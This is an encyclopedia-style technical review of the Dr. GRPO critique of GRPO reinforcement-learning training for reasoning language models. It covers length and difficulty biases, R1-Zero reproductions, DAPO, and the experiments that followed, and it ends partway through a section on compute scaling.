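# Reception and influence of Zichen Liu's Dr. GRPO critique

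## What the critique claimed, and the R1-Zero reproductions it examined

Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", is a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method for training language models. Zichen Liu, Changyu Chen and six colleagues proposed it in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* on 21 March 2025. They argued that GRPO contains two divisions that distort training, and that one of them makes wrong answers grow longer. The Chinese company DeepSeek had used GRPO to train R1-Zero, a model whose answers lengthened steadily as its mathematics improved, and many researchers took the growing length as a sign of growing reasoning ability. If Liu's team was right, a flaw in the training formula could account for part of the increase in length.

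### R1-Zero and its lengthening answers

A base model is a language model that has learned only to continue text. Developers usually turn one into an assistant in stages, starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. R1-Zero-like training skips that stage and applies reinforcement learning to the base model directly. The model responds to questions with checkable answers, and a program scores each response. The algorithm then raises the probability of the tokens (words or fragments of words) in high-scoring responses and lowers it for tokens in low-scoring ones.

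DeepSeek described its version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model, and rewarded correct final answers and a prescribed format, but not length. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the average response kept getting longer. DeepSeek called this an increase in "thinking time" and also reported an "aha moment", when the word "wait" suddenly became common in passages where the model rechecked its work. The company later toned down its anthropomorphic descriptions in response to peer reviewers, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, but it kept the phrase "thinking time". *Ring-Zero* (2026) extends the training approach to a trillion parameters.

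It was reasonable to read longer responses as a sign of more reasoning. Nobody had rewarded long answers, so they seemed to have emerged because they were useful, and they did contain more checking and more alternative attempts. Accuracy and length also both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. But a rise in both during a single run cannot show how much of the extra text helped.

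### The reproductions of early 2025

DeepSeek had outlined its training pipeline only briefly, and several groups set out to reproduce the result on smaller open models. By 24 January 2025, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a version, *TinyZero*, running on Countdown, a game in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. They used base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, as most later projects did. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology trained SimpleRL-Zero from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model on about 8,000 mathematics problems. In PRIME-Zero, a team led by Ganqu Cui added rewards for intermediate steps, derived from the correctness of final answers.

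Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm from which GRPO descends, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Training reward and response length rose together at every size. In the 7-billion run, both jumped at certain points, which the team called "step moments" and interpreted as emerging reasoning ability. The 32-billion model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024 with a tenth of the training steps used for DeepSeek's R1-Zero-style model, which was trained from a Qwen base of the same size and scored 47.0%.

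The interest in response length spread to other kinds of model. In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025), researchers working on a small vision-language model treated increasing response length as a key characteristic of R1's success. When they rewarded length directly, accuracy did not improve.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) raised doubts early, in a 7 February post titled *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*. They looked for self-reflection in base models before any reinforcement learning. Using 500 questions from MATH, a dataset of competition problems, they sampled eight responses to each at ten different levels of randomness and searched for phrases such as "recheck" and "try again". Every model family they tested except Llama-3 already produced such phrases. They called much of this self-reflection superficial. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B,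 most of the reflective phrases occurred in responses that ended in a wrong answer.

They then ran GRPO on Countdown with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 for an unreadable one. Until about step 88, the model mostly learned to earn the format reward. Long wrong responses became rarer, and average length fell. After that, the model made more attempts per question, correct responses lengthened, and average length rose. Liu and colleagues concluded in February that the growth was "a consequence of RL optimizing well-designed rule-based reward functions". Their explanation did not involve the loss formula, and it made the growth look partly benign, since the additional attempts did earn more reward.

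*SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a broader survey from the SimpleRL group also published in March 2025, supports some of these doubts. The group applied GRPO to ten base models and had GPT-4o label reasoning behaviours, because they found keyword counts unreliable. Responses grew longer in nine of the ten models, but in most of the Qwen2.5 models self-reflection did not become more frequent as length grew. In Mistral-Small-24B, however, the share of responses with verification and backtracking rose from nearly 0% to about 50%. Whether longer answers mean more reasoning seems to depend on the base model, and the early reproductions had mostly used one model family.

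### The two divisions in GRPO

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a cheaper alternative to PPO. PPO trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead samples several responses to the same question and uses their average reward as the estimate. For a question $q$, the model produces a group of $G$ responses $o_1, \dots, o_G$ with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$. The advantage of response $i$ is how much better or worse it scored than its group, in units of $S$, the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

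$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{S}$$

Training then maximises

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\,U_i\right]$$

where $U_i$ is a sum over the tokens of response $i$:

$$U_i = \sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}$$

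Here $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of its token $t$ under the current model divided by that token's probability under the model that generated the response. The clipping limits how far one update can move the model. The last term penalises drift from a reference model, and Liu's team set its weight $\beta$ to zero. They objected to the division by the standard deviation in the advantage and to the factor $1/|o_i|$ in the objective.

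The objective in *DeepSeek-R1* treats a whole response as a single unit, so it contains the standard deviation but not the length factor $1/|o_i|$, which comes from the token-by-token form in the earlier paper. The R1 formula alone does not show whether R1-Zero's training code divided by length.

Dividing by response length, through the factor $1/|o_i|$, creates a length bias. Suppose two responses are both wrong and both have an advantage of −1, but one has 200 tokens and the other 2,000. Each token in the short response receives a push of −0.005, and each token in the long one −0.0005. Training therefore discourages the tokens of the short wrong answer ten times as strongly, and over many updates wrong answers tend to get longer. When answers are correct, tokens in shorter ones get a larger boost, so training favors brevity.

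Dividing by the standard deviation changes the weight of whole questions rather than individual responses. With rewards of 0 and 1, and a share $p$ of the group correct, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is largest when half the responses are right and shrinks as they approach all right or all wrong. The difficulty bias is the extra weight this gives to very easy and very hard questions, because dividing by a small number enlarges their advantages.

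Dividing by the standard deviation raises the relative weight of very easy and very hard questions, but GRPO still takes its largest steps on evenly split ones. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) reports that GRPO's step on a question scales with the standard deviation, and that the step without the division scales with its square. In groups of eight, a question with one correct response gets about 66% of the step that an evenly split question gets under GRPO, and about 44% without the division. The extra weight is not clearly a defect, since a model has most left to learn on hard questions. In that paper's simulation of 6,000 questions, GRPO brought the hardest quarter to a mean success rate of 0.99 within 150 steps.

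### Dr. GRPO, and the same division in PPO code

Liu's team simply removed both divisions. The advantage becomes $\tilde{A}_i = R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)$, and the objective, without the drift penalty, becomes

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{Dr. GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\tilde{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\tilde{A}_i\big)\right]$$

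In code, they replaced each response's own length with a fixed divisor, such as the maximum number of tokens a response may have. A constant rescales every token's push equally and leaves their proportions alone. (DAPO, another training recipe of March 2025, changed the same step in a different way.)

Their justification is the textbook derivation of the policy gradient. The gradient of expected reward is an average, over sampled responses, of a sum over tokens. Each term in the sum is the gradient of the token's log-probability times the reward minus a baseline. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the token leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because token probabilities sum to one. The derivation includes neither response length nor a standard deviation. The group mean is not quite independent of the response, since it includes that response's own reward. But multiplying $\tilde{A}_i$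 by $G/(G-1)$ gives exactly the reward minus the average reward of the other responses, which is the estimator used in an older method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out. The learning rate can absorb this constant factor.

PPO's published objective lacks GRPO's length division, but the team found it in the PPO loss of all five open codebases they inspected: the general libraries trl, OpenRLHF and verl, and the project code of SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. They suspected that it was carried over from pretraining, where text fills fixed-size windows and averaging over a window means dividing by a constant. Responses in reinforcement learning vary in length, so the same averaging no longer divides by a constant. Some of the code has changed since March 2025, but at the time, using PPO, as Hu and colleagues had, did not avoid the bias, which could have inflated their length curves as well.

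### What the experiments found

To test the change, Liu and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Unlike the reward in the February runs, it gave no partial credit for format. They evaluated the models on five mathematics benchmarks: AIME 2024, AMC, MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

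At first, training with either GRPO or Dr. GRPO resembled R1-Zero, with reward and response length rising together. When the gains in reward slowed, responses kept getting longer under GRPO but largely stopped growing under Dr. GRPO. Incorrect answers on the benchmarks were much shorter with Dr. GRPO, while accuracy stayed about the same.

For this model, some of the later growth in length did not improve accuracy. The comparison is less informative about the cause because it removes both divisions at once. The length bias would directly explain the pattern, but the difficulty weighting could also contribute, since hard questions tend to draw longer responses. The early growth remained after the correction, so the result does not show that all lengthening is an artefact.

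The team repeated the comparison on Llama-3.2-3B after additional pretraining on mathematical text. In February, they had found no self-reflection in the Llama family. GRPO produced the familiar joint rise in accuracy and response length, while Dr. GRPO kept responses shorter, again with about the same accuracy. The mathematical pretraining affected the scores far more than the choice of algorithm did. With Dr. GRPO, plain Llama-3.2-3B averaged 6.8 across the five benchmarks, and a version with two rounds of extra mathematical pretraining averaged 20.7.

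A comparison in the paper's appendix suggests that the length bias does not fully explain why R1-Zero's answers grew longer. From DeepSeek-V3-Base to R1-Zero, the average incorrect answer to a MATH question grew from 1,039 to 8,206 characters and the average correct answer from 621 to 4,965, both about eightfold. Dividing by length should make correct answers shorter, so it does not by itself predict their growth. The model may have learned to write at length on wrong answers and carried the habit over to right ones, but the paper did not test that. Alternatively, longer reasoning may have helped on DeepSeek's harder training questions. Liu's team attributed the remaining gap in length between correct and incorrect answers to difficulty, since hard questions need longer answers and produce more errors.

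### Base models and Oat-Zero

About half of the paper concerns base models, and those findings affect how one reads every reproduction. DeepSeek-V3-Base produced self-reflection before any reinforcement learning. For nearly half of the questions the team examined, R1-Zero's responses with self-reflection were no more accurate than those without it, even after reinforcement learning. Nathan Lambert, reviewing this work in Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research*, also thought the "aha moment" analyses were overblown, because many models check themselves after pretraining and reinforcement learning makes the behaviour more common.

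The Qwen2.5-Math models did best without a prompt template, the fixed wording that normally surrounds a question. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 38.2 on the five benchmarks without a template and 26.5 with one. The team suspected that Alibaba had pretrained these models on questions and answers joined as plain text. A mismatched template damages an existing ability, and reinforcement learning then repairs it, which makes the improvement look larger than it is. In a similar later result from Alibaba, Qwen Pilot (2026) found that reasoning is more stable when the prompts used in reinforcement learning match the earlier training data.

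Based on these findings, the team designed a deliberately small training recipe. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Dr. GRPO on the harder MATH questions (levels 3 to 5), using Qwen's template, for 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs. The resulting model, Oat-Zero-7B, scored 43.3% on AIME 2024 and averaged 51.4 over the five benchmarks. That average is 13 points above the base model's score without a template and 25 points above its score with one.

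The table compares it with the other reproductions, using the scores Liu's team measured. The column for the four benchmarks other than AIME is calculated from those scores.

| Model | Token limit | AIME 2024 | Mean of the other four | Mean of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oat-Zero-7B | 3,000 | 43.3 | 53.5 | 51.4 |
| PRIME-Zero-7B | 3,000 | 16.7 | 55.9 | 48.0 |
| SimpleRL-Zero-7B | 3,000 | 26.7 | 51.6 | 46.6 |
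| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 8,000 | 13.3 | 54.0 | 45.9 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 3,000 | 13.3 | 50.5 | 43.0 |

Oat-Zero's lead comes entirely from AIME. On the other four benchmarks, PRIME-Zero is ahead of it, and Open-Reasoner-Zero is narrowly ahead when it is allowed 8,000 tokens. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points, and Oat-Zero's 43.3% is 13 correct answers. Zeng and colleagues show how unstable such scores are. They trained a model from the same Qwen2.5-Math-7B base with ordinary GRPO, and it scored 40.0% in a single run, one question short of Oat-Zero, but 24.0% averaged over 32 runs. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was also the only one of their ten base models whose responses did not get notably longer under GRPO.

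The team capped most models at 3,000 tokens because Qwen2.5-Math can handle only about 4,000 in total. This limit favors models with short answers. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs averaged 28.5 under the cap, but 54.7, above Oat-Zero, with 8,000 tokens.

These scores also do not isolate the effect of the loss formula, because the projects differ in training questions, templates and algorithms, and Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the general Qwen2.5 model rather than the mathematical one. Lambert wished that both the Dr. GRPO paper and the DAPO paper had compared final performance more thoroughly, and wrote that it would be hard to call changes of this kind crucial until they improved results.

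## Arguments over the mathematics

Later analyses support Liu and colleagues' derivation of Dr. GRPO. The disagreements are about what follows from it, specifically whether a longer answer should carry more weight in training and whether average reward is the best thing to maximise.

### What "unbiased" means

An estimate of a gradient is unbiased if its average over many samples equals the true gradient. Here the true gradient is that of the expected reward, $\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(q,o)]$. Since $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, it equals

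$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(q,o)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\big] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|o|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\,\big(R(q,o) - B\big)\right]$$

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. The baseline $B$ adds nothing to the gradient on average, because $\sum_{o_t} \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = \nabla_\theta \sum_{o_t} \pi_\theta = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$.

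The policy gradient of expected reward sums over the tokens in a response without dividing by the response's length, $|o|$. Dividing by $|o|$ gives the gradient of a different quantity. GRPO's original rule, the sample average, averages the loss within each response and then across responses. With the baseline held fixed, it follows the gradient of $\mathbb{E}[(R-B)/|o|]$, the advantage per token, so the model can reduce the penalty for a wrong answer by making the response longer.

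Dr. GRPO's baseline, the group's mean reward, includes the reward of the response itself. This only rescales the unbiased advantage of REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO):

$$R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G) = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i - b_i)$$

Here $b_i$ is the average reward of the other $G-1$ responses. On average, Dr. GRPO's estimate therefore has the same direction as the true gradient, but only three quarters of its size in groups of four and seven eighths in groups of eight.

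All this holds exactly only for the first update after the model generates its responses. Later updates use responses from a slightly older version of the model, and clipping removes part of the correction for that difference. Nathan Lambert wrote in his Interconnects review that he had heard doubts about the paper's mathematics that arose "when you go deeper into implementation", but he did not say what they were.

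### DAPO's divisor

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance Seed and Tsinghua University, is dated 17 March, four days before the critique, so it was not a response to Liu's work. The DAPO team had noticed the same weakness in the sample average. It barely penalised tokens in very long responses, which often contained gibberish and repetition, and this led to what the team called an unhealthy increase in length. The team also said that the model learned too little from the reasoning in long correct answers.

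Its remedy was the prompt average, which divides a group's summed token losses by the group's total number of tokens, $L = |o_1| + \dots + |o_G|$:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i,t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\hat{A}_i\big)$$

DAPO keeps GRPO's advantage $\hat{A}_i$, including the division by the standard deviation, so it changed only one of the two divisions that Liu's team objected to. It also discards every group whose responses are all right or all wrong, and it allows larger upward than downward changes in token probabilities.

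Lambert liked DAPO's divisor a little better than Dr. GRPO's because it moves the length normalisation outside the group instead of removing it. He leaned towards normalising per question, since a model has to learn different behaviours for different questions. He expected the data to matter more for improving final performance.

### One group under three rules

An example shows how far the rules differ. Suppose a model answers one question four times. Two answers are correct, with 100 and 400 tokens, and two are wrong, with 200 and 1,300 tokens. The mean reward is 0.5, so the advantages before any division by the standard deviation are +0.5 and −0.5. The table gives the weight on each token in hundred-thousandths. The last column shows the weights under Dr. GRPO, which divides each response's summed loss by a constant, here 3,000, and then averages over the four responses.

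| | Sample average | Prompt average | Fixed divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each token, correct answer of 100 | +125.0 | +25.0 | +4.2 |
| Each token, correct answer of 400 | +31.3 | +25.0 | +4.2 |
| Each token, wrong answer of 200 | −62.5 | −25.0 | −4.2 |
| Each token, wrong answer of 1,300 | −9.6 | −25.0 | −4.2 |
| All tokens in correct answers | +25,000 | +12,500 | +2,083 |
| All tokens in wrong answers | −25,000 | −37,500 | −6,250 |

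Under the sample average, a token in the short wrong answer is weighted 6.5 times as heavily as a token in the long one. The prompt average and the fixed divisor both remove that difference. Within this group, the two differ only by a factor of six, which changes the size of the update but not its direction.

The direction changes once training combines groups of different total length. If a second question's four answers are each twice as long, 4,000 tokens in all instead of 2,000, the prompt average gives its tokens a weight of 12.5, half as much as before, while the fixed divisor still gives them 4.2. DAPO's rule therefore keeps a length bias between questions, because tokens count for less when a question draws long answers. The same happens when one question produces a short group at one step and a long group at another, so the prompt average is not strictly unbiased even for a single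 question.

The last two rows of the table show a side effect of both newer rules. The wrong answers carry three times the total weight of the correct ones because they average 750 tokens against 250. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, call this sign-length coupling. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so if every token has the same divisor, the ratio of positive to negative weight equals the ratio of the average lengths. The sample average avoids the coupling by giving every response the same total.

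Whether the coupling is a defect depends on what should count equally. The derivation gives every response's log-probability the same weight, but that log-probability is a sum over tokens, so a long response carries more total weight. This does not bias the average update away from the true gradient. In a finite batch, however, a few long wrong answers can dominate a step, so individual updates may be noisy.

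Huang and colleagues propose averaging separately over the tokens of the correct answers and those of the wrong answers, then weighting each average by the number of responses in its set. In the example, every correct token would get +50 and every wrong token −16.7, and the totals would balance. But if all the wrong answers doubled in length, the penalty on each of their tokens would halve, which would bring back some of the original length bias, now for the wrong answers as a set.

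### Does Dr. GRPO reward verbosity?

*MAD GRPO* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, argues that Dr. GRPO introduces a bias towards verbosity because, without length normalisation, the update from a response grows with the number of tokens, so long correct answers get larger boosts than short ones. The article acknowledges that long wrong answers also get larger penalties, but gives this little weight in its conclusion.

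In the four-answer example, the penalties dominate because 65% of all the token weight pushes against the 1,300-token wrong answer. If the correct answers had been the long ones, the boosts would have dominated, but then longer answers really would have earned more reward. When length and correctness are unrelated, the large boosts and large penalties cancel on average, so a fixed divisor creates no general preference for length.

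The charge has some merit when Dr. GRPO is compared with GRPO. GRPO's division by length favours shorter correct answers, and Dr. GRPO removes that pressure. Dr. GRPO also has no penalty for length, so if much longer answers are even slightly more accurate, training can push the model toward them. Developers who want short answers need to include length in the reward.

The article's own proposal restores the length division and replaces the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a reward from the group's median. This works badly when rewards are only 0 or 1. If nine of ten answers are wrong, the median reward and the median absolute deviation are both 0. The wrong answers then get an advantage of zero, and the correct one gets an enormous advantage, limited only by a small safety constant and optional clipping.

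In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues attribute longer answers to how training assigns credit. A checker scores only the finished answer, and GRPO gives every token in it the same advantage, scaled by length. They argue that this setup makes GRPO nearly equivalent to repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own answers, raising the probability of correct ones and lowering that of wrong ones. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Countdown, both GRPO and this kind of fine-tuning eventually made wrong answers much longer, but fine-tuning on correct answers alone did not.

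These results are consistent with the length bias, since responses grow longer only when the model trains on wrong answers, but they do not show that equal credit across tokens is at fault. When the only reward comes at the end, the reward still to come is the same at every token, so the policy gradient also gives every token the same credit. The distortion comes from scaling by length, which Dr. GRPO removes. Samineni and colleagues do not list Dr. GRPO among their baselines.

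### What dividing by the standard deviation optimises

The argument over dividing by the standard deviation is mostly about hard questions. If a model answers one question correctly once in ten attempts and another five times in ten, the standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.5. Under GRPO, the one correct answer to the harder question has an advantage of 0.9/0.3 = 3, and each correct answer to the easier question has an advantage of 0.5/0.5 = 1. Dr. GRPO omits the division, so the advantages are 0.9 and 0.5. The correct answer to the harder question still has the larger advantage, but it is 1.8 times as large instead of three times.

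According to the Interconnects review, Lambert's colleague Costa Huang objected to removing the standard deviation because one correct answer among nine failures may be what the model most needs to learn from. Lambert found the removal clever, but thought that an even spread of difficulty in the training data could achieve the same effect.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DisCO*, took Huang's side of the argument further. They rewrote GRPO's objective as a contrast between correct and wrong answers, multiplied by a weight for each question. With a success rate of $p$, the weight is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in GRPO and $p(1-p)$ in Dr. GRPO. They concluded that Dr. GRPO still has a difficulty bias because its weight, like GRPO's, is small for very hard and very easy questions. They wrote that Dr. GRPO at least mitigates the imbalance, but it
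 increases the imbalance relative to a question with a 50% success rate. A question with a 10% success rate has 60% of that question's weight under GRPO and 36% under Dr. GRPO.

Liu's team objected that GRPO gives extreme questions too much weight, while Li and colleagues object that it gives them too little, because the two teams judge it by different standards. Li's team wants the contrast between right and wrong answers to count equally for every question, whereas Liu's team wants to maximise the average success rate.

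The weight $p(1-p)$ follows directly from that second aim. Write $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ for the average gradients of the log-probability over correct and wrong answers. The gradient of the success rate is $\nabla p = p\,\bar{s}_+$. Averaged over all answers the log-probability gradient is zero, so $p\,\bar{s}_+ + (1-p)\,\bar{s}_- = 0$. Combining the two gives

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

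Anyone who maximises the average success rate gets this weight, whatever the algorithm. Removing it means choosing another objective.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out the objective for each choice. They showed that several common algorithms each maximise an increasing function of $p$, averaged over questions. The table gives their results for large groups, ignoring length. The last column is calculated from the weights and assumes both questions have the same contrast between correct and wrong answers.

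| Rule | Function of $p$ it maximises | Weight on the contrast | Question at 10% relative to one at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No division (Dr. GRPO) | $p$ | $p(1-p)$ | 36% |
| Divide by standard deviation (GRPO) | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 60% |
| Divide by variance | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | $1$ | 100% |
| Train on correct answers only | $\log p$ | $1-p$ | 180% |

Li's team tested the equal weighting in the third row. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using GRPO without the weight, more questions reached a 100% success rate and fewer stayed at 0%. Their complete method beat GRPO by an average of 7% on six benchmarks, but it also replaced the clipping and the drift penalty, so that margin does not measure the effect of the weighting alone.

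Davis and Recht saw no reason to prefer any of these functions to plain $p$, which favours Dr. GRPO. But they did not think any one choice was best in general. A sufficiently flexible model that maximises any of the functions answers every question correctly. They compared the dispute to arguing over two standard loss functions for classification, where the better one varies by task. In practice, training stops well short of the maximum, so the choice affects which questions the model learns first.

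The July 2026 paper *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* gives an exact version for the finite groups that real training uses. If $k$ of $G$ answers are correct, GRPO's update on the question is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where the averages now run over the sampled answers. For Dr. GRPO, $\sigma^2$ takes the place of $\sigma$. DAPO keeps GRPO's update and replaces the groups in which $\sigma$ is zero. The unification covers only the standard deviation: it leaves out the length divisors, on which DAPO and Dr. GRPO both depart from GRPO.

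The paper also estimates how much the choice matters, using 215,608 mathematics problems and the success rates of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In very large groups, questions with success rates below 10% or above 90% would receive 24.7% of the training signal under GRPO and 13.9% under Dr. GRPO. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were much closer, at 17.0% and 14.3%. Small groups often contain no correct answers to a hard question, in which case neither method gets a training signal from it. On this dataset, 44% of groups of eight would be entirely correct or entirely wrong.

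In the same simulation, the hardest quarter of questions reached a mean success rate of 0.88 with Dr. GRPO and 0.99 with GRPO. This supports Costa Huang's concern, but some of the gap may reflect slower training, since $\sigma$ is never more than 0.5 and Dr. GRPO's steps are therefore at most half as large as GRPO's at the same learning rate. Each simulated question also had its own parameter, so progress on one could not help or hurt another, whereas in a language model it can.

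### Rewards that are not simply right or wrong

The case against dividing by the standard deviation is stronger when rewards can take intermediate values. *Learning When to Think* (2026) considers a reward that shrinks slightly with every token of reasoning. Suppose all the answers in a group are correct, and the shorter half earn 0.98 while the longer half earn 0.96. The standard deviation is 0.01, so GRPO turns these differences into advantages of +1 and −1, as large as those in a group that is half right and half wrong. Training then focuses on shortening answers to questions the model has already solved. The paper's method subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

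A different problem arises when outcomes are partly random: *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) reports that GRPO makes models overconfident on such tasks, and counts this as evidence against dividing by the standard deviation. For example, a model might forecast an event that occurs 70% of the time and receive as its reward the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. All forecasts in a group face the same outcome, so higher ones score better if the event occurs and lower ones score better if it does not. Without the division, the downward push when the event does not occur grows as the forecast approaches 100%, and the upward and downward pushes balance at 70%. The division makes both pushes the same size, and because upward pushes are more frequent, the forecast drifts towards 100%. In this case the division changes the forecast the model finally learns, as well as the order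 in which it learns.

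## Controlled experiments on the two changes

Most later experiments tested only part of Dr. GRPO. Several replaced GRPO's sample average with DAPO's prompt average, and others changed the standard deviation term, but few used a fixed divisor. The prompt-average results are still relevant to the critique because the prompt average and the fixed divisor both weight tokens equally within a group, and differ only in how they weight tokens across groups of different total length.

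### Sample average against prompt average

The earliest test is in *DAPO*. The team trained Qwen2.5-32B with plain GRPO, then added its techniques one at a time and scored each version on AIME 2024, averaging over 32 attempts. Plain GRPO reached 30%. Changes to clipping and to the treatment of overlong responses raised the score to 41%, the prompt average raised it to 42%, and replacing groups whose answers were all right or all wrong raised it to 50%.

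One percentage point on AIME is about a third of a question. The team kept the prompt average anyway and credited it with more stable training and healthier growth in response length. Adding it after the reward already penalised overlong responses may have hidden some of its effect. All versions divided by the group's standard deviation, and none used a fixed divisor.

In August 2025, Zihe Liu, Jiashun Liu and colleagues, a different group from Alibaba and several universities, published a broader comparison in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using both base models and aligned ones, which have already gone through post-training. They prepared sets of 5,000 easy, medium and hard problems and evaluated the models on six mathematics benchmarks.

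The 8-billion-parameter base model learned faster and peaked higher with the prompt average than with the sample average, especially on hard problems. In most runs, the aligned version learned faster and reached higher final accuracy with the sample average. The team suggested that aligned models already reason steadily, so weighting tokens equally is unnecessary or even harmful, but did not test this explanation. The aligned models also had less room to show a difference, because further training raised their accuracy by only about 2%. This study did not test a fixed divisor either.

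Huang and colleagues reported a similar split in May 2026, when they tested Balanced Aggregation, their rule that averages separately over correct and wrong answers. They trained two models for 500 steps on each of two problem sets, with groups of 16, and left the rest of the DAPO recipe unchanged. They attribute the prompt average to both Dr. GRPO and DAPO, but no run used Dr. GRPO's fixed divisor. The table gives mean accuracy over six mathematics and coding benchmarks, at its peak and at the end of training.

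| Model and training data | Sample average | Prompt average | Balanced Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8 / 34.5 | 36.0 / 33.6 | 36.3 / 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1 / 31.7 | 35.4 / 32.9 | 34.2 / 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5 / 44.8 | 48.8 / 43.6 | 49.3 / 47.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1 / 46.1 | 48.4 / 43.5 | 48.8 / 46.4 |

Huang and colleagues concluded that the prompt average suits Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the sample average suits Qwen3-1.7B. Their results support this only loosely. On DAPO-17k, the prompt average finished below the sample average even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and on Polaris it peaked slightly higher for Qwen3-1.7B. The late decline was more consistent, with the prompt average losing the most accuracy between its peak and the end in all four settings. Balanced Aggregation finished highest in three of the four. However, many of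 these gaps are under one point, and Huang and colleagues give no estimate of how much repeated runs would vary.

The team attributed the split to response lengths. Lengths varied more with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which disadvantages the sample average. The gap in length between wrong and correct answers was larger with Qwen3-1.7B, which worsens sign-length coupling under the prompt average. Both measurements fit the theory, but the team compared only two models, and many other differences between them could explain the split equally well.

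### Ceilings and efficiency

If one method is ahead after a few hundred steps, it may simply learn faster, or it may be heading for a better final result. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to separate these possibilities in a project that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They measured the success rate $R_C$ on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems after an amount of computation $C$, and fitted an S-shaped curve to each run:

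$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting success rate and $A$ is the ceiling that the run approaches with unlimited computation. The other two parameters describe efficiency. The midpoint, $C_{\text{mid}}$, is the computation needed for half the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. The team's final recipe, ScaleRL, had a ceiling of 0.61, a midpoint of 2,542 GPU-hours and a $B$ of 1.92. On that curve, a run makes about 93% of its eventual gain by 10,000 GPU-hours. A method with a lower ceiling can lead early on if it is more efficient.

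In runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours on an 8-billion-parameter model, the team first compared the sample average, the prompt average and the token average, which divides by all the tokens in the batch. They did not test the fixed divisor. They adopted the prompt average because it had the highest ceiling.

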